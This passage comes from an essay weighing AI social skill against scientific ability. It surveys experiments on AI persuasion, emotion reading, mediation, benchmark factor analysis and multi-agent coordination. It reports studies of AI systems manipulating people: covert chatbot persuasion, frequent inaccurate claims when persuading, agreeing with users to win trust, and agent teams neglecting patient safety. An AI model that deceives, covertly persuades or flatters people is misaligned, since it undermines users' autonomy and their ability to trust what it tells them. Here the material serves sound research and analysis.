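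The same systems have done much worse where there is no such check. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of the Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read" and described the published write-up as "AI slop". Lean had accepted the proof, but it does not test whether a reader can follow one. Similarly, Claude and a few people made the Riemann proof more than 200 times shorter in five days, a task a computer can score by counting lines and confirming that the theorems are unchanged. There is no such score for explaining why the hypothesis is true, and that explanation is still unfinished.

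Kapoor and colleagues have less evidence that the gap is growing. They have published only one set of results on open-ended research, and showing a trend takes at least two. They plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models. Their claim will look strong if agents keep proving famous conjectures while reviewers still reject the agents' papers. If the papers improve as quickly as the proofs did between 2025 and 2026, agents were probably just going to master the open-ended steps later.

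## Social skill: understanding, persuading and mediating between people

Social skill is partly verifiable. Researchers can count how many people sign a petition or accept a compromise. But a person, unlike a proof checker, can refuse, learn from experience and push back. Social skill also consists of several abilities, and "vastly superhuman" would mean something different for each:

- Understanding: it infers what people believe, want and feel, including what they hide, better than their close friends do.
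- Persuasion: it changes what people think or do far more than the best human persuaders can, even when listeners have reasons to resist, and the change lasts.
- Negotiation: it regularly gets better deals than the best negotiators from parties who are free to walk away.
- Mediation: it finds terms that opposing sides accept and keep, in disputes where skilled mediators have failed.
- Keeping trust: people still rely on it after years of comparing its advice with the results.

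The other person limits what any of these skills can achieve. If a seller will take no less than £80,000 for a boat, the buyer's negotiator, however clever, can't get a lower price unless the seller's wishes or beliefs change, and changing them takes persuasion.

### Reading feelings

Language models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, ten times each. One question asks what someone most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves their workplace, and the choices include relief and regret. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

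Those people were mostly students and online workers, so the comparison is with ordinary people, not experienced therapists. Experts or psychological theories also determine which answers count as correct, which favors a model trained on the theories. Simple memorization probably doesn't explain the scores, though, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests that 467 people found about as hard as the originals.

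A model that recognizes emotions well may still respond to them poorly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models in Chinese and English. GPT-5 had the second-best average in both languages on questions about recognizing and reasoning about emotions, but in conversation it came last in Chinese and second to last in English. When a woman said her husband had come home late for their anniversary dinner and without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out what she had left unsaid, that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers.

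None of the nine models got more than 38% of the questions about hidden emotions right in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the test's answer was dislike. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. It is also hard to know the right answer when someone is hiding a feeling, so a better test would compare a model's guess with what the person later admits and with the guesses of the person's friends.

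### AI against champion debaters

Some earlier studies found AI more persuasive than humans, and others found the reverse. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), differences in context explained much of the disagreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders than earlier studies had. People recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

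| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift toward their side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of topics and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
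| Most of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The best persuaders in every group except the first could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual debaters and lay persuaders was higher than the AI average.

The AI won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of factual claims a group made almost perfectly predicted how persuasive it was.

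In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. The lead might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150, and an AI would need two minutes to say one of its usual messages aloud.

### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier and larger set of experiments separated the possible causes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average shift was 9.4 points, and several factors changed it:

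- Information: models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.
- Training: a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently were 3.5 points apart.
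- Size: ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points.
- Personalization: information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added 0.4 points.

The effect of model size is small even at the current pace of investment. At the growth rates for hardware and spending that Genewein and colleagues estimate, computing power increases by a factor of about 3.75 each year, which would add less than one point a year. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

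With the most persuasive combination of these factors, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. But about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise.

The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But listeners do little to keep a model honest. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener suspected lying.

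Most of the persuasive effect fades. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. When the researchers followed up with participants in the contests with debaters and canvassers five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions is of limited use if they don't act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

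The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Mixing all the strategies, including getting people to plan the action and starting with small commitments, increased it by 23.7 points. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters who had not yet signed.

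AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of the experiments with expert persuaders. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude increased it by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

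### Eight weeks of secret persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to secretly argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit the conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

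Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the users had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The secret campaign would have shifted it by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

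The secret campaign was weak partly because the chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. Four in ten users in that group never saw the topic mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But users whose chats had more openings were no more persuaded, even though they received more than twice as many arguments.

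Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be subtle and had not trained it for persuasion, so a determined company might achieve more. But a bolder campaign would be easier to detect and probably drive more users away.

### Is there a ceiling?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction about persuasion that compares AI with trained people and covers only persuading listeners to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because in many tests of persuasion the listener loses nothing by being persuaded, and because people often give to charity willingly.

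There may be a limit to how persuasive a superintelligence could be. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, since anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. When an action really is bad for someone, the good arguments are against it, and that person can wait, check the facts or ask a friend. Con artists have also had centuries to discover which tricks work, so there may be few left for a machine to find.

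In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by paying people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People working alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the human partners, and people earned less when they were misled.

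The results also support the idea that people learn. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for a wrong answer. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's false arguments, people followed its advice about 61% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

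Neither this quiz nor any of the other experiments meets all the conditions of the prediction:

| Experiment | Human competitors | What people did | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments about policy | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | Changed a stated opinion | Nothing |
| Save the Children | Professional canvassers | Gave away real money | Up to £1, for a popular cause |
| Petitions | None | Signed with their names | Very little |
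| Quiz | Paid but untrained persuaders | Chose a wrong answer | Part of a small reward |
| Secret persuasion | None | Changed a stated opinion | Nothing |

The donation and quiz experiments come closest, and AI clearly won both. Claude had three times the canvassers' effect, which makes it harder to argue that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion in general. But giving 20 pence to a children's charity is very different from handing over one's savings, so the prediction could still be right about serious harm.

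Experiments may never show how well AI can manipulate people when the stakes are high because, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, with decisions about finance, health and public policy. The model could change both beliefs and behavior, but they compared it with written information cards, not with human persuaders. It was not reliably more successful when it used more manipulative tactics. Police and bank records of fraud might be better evidence of what happens when a lot of money is at stake.

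Wariness may also protect people less than Mercier's argument suggests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot recommended products to shoppers, and one product in five was sponsored. The researchers told shoppers that some products would be promoted and labelled the sponsored ones. Even so, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product after the chatbot argued for it, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The researchers had picked the sponsored products at random, so choosing one was not necessarily a bad decision.

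An AI's influence over a large population could depend more on how many people it talks to than on how persuasive it is. Even if there is a limit to what one conversation can do, an AI can have a great many conversations. Suppose that one person in a thousand can be talked into a ruinous investment. A human swindler who talks to ten people a day would find a victim every hundred days on average. An AI that is no more persuasive but talks to a million people a day would find about a thousand victims daily.

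It is less clear that patience compounds in the same way. Suppose an AI talks to the same person every month, each conversation has the same effect, and 40% of the total survives from one month to the next. Then the effect levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7$$

times that of a single conversation. The measured effects fade more slowly after the first month, so the true limit could be higher. On the other hand, the listener may get tired of the arguments, as seems to have happened in the quiz.

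There is also little evidence yet that knowing a listener better helps. Personalization was the weakest factor in the large British experiments. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than from the model's information about them. But an assistant that had read someone's messages for ten years would have far more information about that person than any of these models had.

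### Negotiation and mediation

A good debater isn't necessarily a good negotiator, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested. It can also be hard to tell social skill from other abilities. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. It scored more than twice the average of the human players. But in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won through better strategy and was poor at persuasion and deception.

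A mediator doesn't take sides, and the main obstacle is often time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of donor kidneys in the US. In the early 2000s, people objected that the rules for allocating kidneys were unfair to some groups. Patients, doctors and other experts worked out a new formula that won wide praise, but it took them 20 years.

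Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and other researchers described in 2024, was an attempt to speed up such discussions. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that the whole group might accept.
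3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner, or the best few.
5. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one in the same way.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed more to the results than the drafting did. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups also became less divided. The system at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities somewhat more weight after the round of criticism.

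A preference of 56% is far from vastly superhuman, especially since the human mediators were paid participants, not professional mediators. The difference in speed was larger, with the machine taking seconds and the people several minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider speed, fairness and the ability to handle large groups more important than any superhuman skill. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save the participants any work, since they still have to read the statements, write responses and come back for the next round.

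Some critics also doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize consensus may undermine people's freedom to reach their own conclusions through discussion. An earlier system avoided this problem by leaving the conversation to the participants. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political chat an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person found the conversation better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy.

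Mediation is harder when someone has to give something up than when people only have to endorse a statement, such as one about the voting age. A farmer who accepts a limit on water, for example, may lose part of a crop. A better mediator can find a compromise that the parties have overlooked, or help them believe each other's promises. If every agreement would leave one side worse off than no agreement, someone has to compensate that side or change its mind.

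### Keeping trust

People already tend to trust AI advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But those who had talked to the AI offered £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The advisers weren't told to persuade anyone, so this doesn't contradict the results for Save the Children.

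The AI endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The more participants felt that an adviser, human or AI, agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. Agreement is an easy way to win trust in a single conversation about a lottery prize, but a government that relied on an AI for years would also need it to point out failing policies, and would have to keep listening when it did.

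## Whether scientific and social ability can be separated

A machine might discover a cure for a disease but be unable to persuade anyone to take it. Whether scientific and social ability can be separated in this way involves three questions: whether systems good at one tend to be good at the other, whether engineers can build one without the other, and whether one would be of much use without the other.

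### How factor analysis works

To find out whether abilities go together, psychologists use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the scores on many tests. Suppose five imaginary AI models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 |
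| E | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, is 0.9 between mathematics and programming, 0.5 between mathematics and conversation, and 0.6 between programming and conversation. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. The weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.62 for programming and 0.50 for conversation, and this sum accounts for 78% of the variation in the table. Statisticians call a dominant dimension with a positive weight on every test a general factor. Model E ranks first on this factor but only third in conversation, so a strong general factor is compatible with brilliant scientific ability and mediocre social skills.

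The result also depends on which tests are in the set. A set might contain nine technical tests, each correlated at 0.9 with the other eight, and one social test unrelated to any of them. A single dimension would still account for 82% of the variation, even though social ability in this example is independent of technical ability.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Real benchmark scores have a very strong general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 language models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of people. Part of this is because later models are better at nearly everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed that trend. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports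 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another set.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the share was only about half, and also found a weak second dimension. Models that scored high on this dimension were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Krakauer saw signs of a different second dimension in models released since September 2024, with long chains of reasoning at one end and recall at the other, but analyzed only four models.

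Neither dimension separates scientific from social ability, but these tests were unlikely to reveal such a separation. None of Krakauer's five tests measures social ability, and the tests that count most toward Epoch AI's general factor mainly cover science, mathematics, programming and games.

A general factor also need not be a general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it may largely reflect the size of the language model. The dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that treats size separately. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight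 evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. (Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions of Claude are much better at mathematics.) If the contingent explanation is right, a developer could build a model with scientific ability but no social skills by leaving out the social training.

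### When the tests include social skill

*NICE* (2026) points out that few benchmarks evaluate social intelligence as a whole. Those that measure part of it have given conflicting results on how closely it tracks academic ability. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on a written test of emotional intelligence and scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) reported that 13 models' social scores correlated much less with their academic scores than the academic scores did with one another.

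Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialArena*, had people compare the replies of 15 models in thousands of invented social situations, such as a struggling employee having coffee with a former colleague whose company has just raised money. They call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving. Their main evidence is that some models that do equally well on technical benchmarks ranked far apart in these comparisons. This shows some independence, but they mention only two such pairs, and the smallest models still ranked lowest, as would be expected if one general ability underlay both skills.

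Some of the conflict probably comes from mixing up understanding people with dealing with them. Replying well to an upset friend is a different kind of task from answering a multiple-choice question about feelings, which is much like any other exam question. In SocialArena, the judges' most frequent comments were more about what the models did, such as failing to calm an argument, than about what they failed to notice. In *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark on persuasion, models that understood people better usually also acted better, but some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the two tasks. The evidence is thin, but I tentatively think understanding people is more closely related to the general factor than dealing with them is.

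### People and groups

Researchers have studied the general factor in people for much longer. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and later researchers found the same pattern across many populations. Krakauer notes that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and that they predict school results and job performance. Researchers still disagree about what causes the general factor. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that it could arise without any single general ability, if each test draws on a large sample of small, unrelated mental processes and the samples overlap.

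Tests of emotional ability fit this pattern. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues found that these tests measure a distinct ability that is related to the general factor in the same way as other broad abilities, such as reasoning with numbers. A person who is good at mathematics is therefore somewhat more likely than average to be good at reading emotions, though there are many exceptions.

Social skill may matter more when people have to think together. Anita Woolley and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in performance. This factor correlated more strongly with members' average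 social sensitivity (0.26), measured by asking them to name the emotion in photographs of eyes, than with their average intelligence (0.15). Groups also did better when members shared speaking turns more equally.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). They ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking made no difference, and the eyes test seemed to matter mostly because intelligent people do better on it. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. Their analysis supported the original factor and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. Even in Woolley's own data, social sensitivity's correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the differences between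 groups, so it is at most one part of what makes a good team.

### Scientific systems without social skill

AlphaFold shows that a narrow scientific ability can be built without any social ability. It predicts the shape into which a chain of amino acids will fold. It compares the chain with related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest, its typical error was about one angstrom, roughly the width of an atom, and the next best method's was almost three times as large. But AlphaFold also has little scientific creativity, since people chose the question and decide what to do with the answers.

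In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed covering the remaining steps with a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. One might design molecules and another translate speeches, while others would develop new services on request. Together, they could do whatever a superintelligence could, but a laboratory could use the chemistry services without the diplomatic ones. So far, developers have mostly built general models instead. General language models overtook the specialized programs that used to translate and summarize text, and general models also found this year's famous proofs.

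Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a different cut in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict, but it would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those with better support:

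$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{t} P(\text{answer} \mid t)\,P(t \mid \text{data})$$

Here $t$ stands for each theory in turn. Suppose one theory has a 70% chance of being true and implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, while the only other theory has a 30% chance of being true and implies a 20% chance. The system would calculate the drug's chance of working as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

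A Scientist AI would still have to know a great deal about people. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, possibly by mistake or to deceive, and would have to consider why they wrote it. But it would not aim to influence its readers. The design therefore separates understanding people from trying to influence them, which is a more modest separation than one between scientific and social ability.

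Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research with a system that can learn to outperform people at any task humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Yann LeCun, one of the four researchers, has long criticized the idea that human intelligence is general. The four argue that an AI that predicts how proteins fold, for example, should not also have to fold laundry, because a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them, and because training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each.

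They concede that tasks with a common structure can help each other, and that some large models already specialize by sending each input to only a few parts of the network. The argument therefore depends on how much science and social life have in common, and the correlations between benchmarks suggest at least some overlap. A large enough budget would also reduce the pressure to choose, as with Kelly's car. Their definition also covers every human task, including negotiation. An adaptable system could learn social skills whenever someone wanted it to, so the copies doing science would lack those skills only if people chose not to teach them.

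### What human text brings with it

A model trained on human writing learns about people even if its makers don't intend it to. Kearns points out that text on the internet records the results of human thinking, including political argument, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modeling that thinking. For example, knowing why someone is turning down an invitation helps predict the next line of their email. Training only on scientific papers would not entirely prevent this, because scientists write papers partly to convince skeptical colleagues. AlphaFold avoided the problem by learning from protein sequences and measured shapes, but data like these exist for only some parts of science.

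Training for other purposes can also improve a model's social ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better at mathematics and logic, as expected, but also at inferring what people think. Developers have more control over how a model uses this ability than over whether it acquires it. For example, rewarding persuasive replies makes some models considerably more persuasive, and developers can omit that training.

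Science itself probably also requires social skill. Semmelweis had strong evidence in 1847 that handwashing saved mothers' lives, but many doctors rejected it, and his post at the hospital ended two years later. Disinfection became standard only decades afterwards. Research also needs people to share data, agree on what to test and admit when a favorite idea has failed. A machine without social skill would have to leave all this to human colleagues. That matters less when others can easily check the result. Biologists could compare AlphaFold's predictions with their own measurements, so they needed little persuasion.

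### The case against solipsistic superintelligence

Predicting people's behavior differs from predicting a protein's shape because people change their behavior when a machine starts to exploit it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* on this difference. They call a system "solipsistic" if its developers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, unaffected by the system, and other agents as mere parts of that world. Most training and testing works this way. For instance, a benchmark's questions stay the same whatever strategy a model uses.

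Their opening example takes place in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI assistants make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, but tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get dinner. To describe such cases, let $\theta$ be how aggressively a system exploits a pattern, $J$ how well it does after deployment, and $\pi_j$ the behavior of each other party $j$. Then

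$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

The first term on the right is the gain if nobody reacts, and the sum is the effect of the reactions. Suppose that each extra phantom booking would bring an assistant 0.2 more tables if restaurants did nothing, but that their response would take away 0.3. Judging by past data, more phantom bookings would look better, but each extra one would leave the assistant 0.1 tables worse off. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements instead of bad ones, and they doubt that training ever more capable problem-solvers in isolation will produce it.

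Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why a superintelligence might not be able to predict people's reactions: nobody has data on how people would behave around a system that has never existed, people may react to the prediction itself, and too many parties interact to be modeled. They add that even if the predictions were accurate, people would have good reason to reject an arrangement imposed on them without a say.

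People's reactions to predictions are less of a problem than they seem, because a forecaster can sometimes allow for them. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can still be correct if voters' reactions are predictable. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a forecast, and each point of predicted support above 50% moves half a point of the vote to the underdog. If the forecast were 60%, the candidate would get only 55%, but a forecast of about 56.7% would be correct. The forecaster still has to know how voters will react, so the lack of past data remains a serious obstacle.

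The formula shows that strong, harmful reactions can make a capable system's results worse, but not how often this happens. Current models are also less solipsistic than the label suggests, because they learn from text full of people reacting to one another. Trivedi and colleagues expect isolated training to keep working in narrow fields. Their argument therefore applies to areas such as markets, hospitals and governments, where many of the world's problems are, rather than to mathematics or protein folding.

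### Experiments with teams of agents

If cooperation came automatically with ability, a team of capable agents should do at least as well as one of its members working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

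The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to give up one goal, and teams were more willing than single agents to miss sepsis cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two weakest.

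Greater ability does not always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases, but the gap was only 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects. This explanation fit the news task less well. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program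 and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

All the agents in these teams had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. It compared one coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

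| Setting | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
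| Patients sharing a clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures had different causes. In the computing-budget task, many agents in large teams never did anything. Among Claude Sonnet 5's agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic task, when Opus 5's team failed to see an urgent patient in time, at least one agent usually had all the facts about that patient, but nobody booked the appointment. The personal assistants often placed the order before reading the message with the special request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed runs, 46% succeeded without any change,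 and 73% succeeded when the agent couldn't place the order until it had read its messages.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another directly and had only shared notes and the calendar. Copies of one model can also fail to coordinate because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided their requests between two services, and a group could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. When the agents had the same information, groups left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss much more than giving all nine the same number.

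These results support Trivedi and colleagues' premise that good individual behavior is not enough to produce a good collective result. They give less support to the idea that cooperation requires a new approach to AI research, because a designated leader, a clearer instruction or a simple rule in the software often closed the gap. In the clinic and the programmers' queue, teams beat the coordinator, though only the teams received the extra instructions. Human organizations rely on the same kinds of arrangements, which let people cooperate without unusual social skill. But someone must have the authority to introduce these arrangements, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person when agents that belong to strangers share a resource.

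## How more thinking becomes more discovery

Even a perfectly coordinated team of AI agents would supply only thinking, and research needs other things too. Economists have studied for decades how the number of researchers affects the pace of progress. Their standard equation gives a rough estimate of what many artificial researchers could achieve.

### The idea production function

Economists call the equation an idea production function:

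$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

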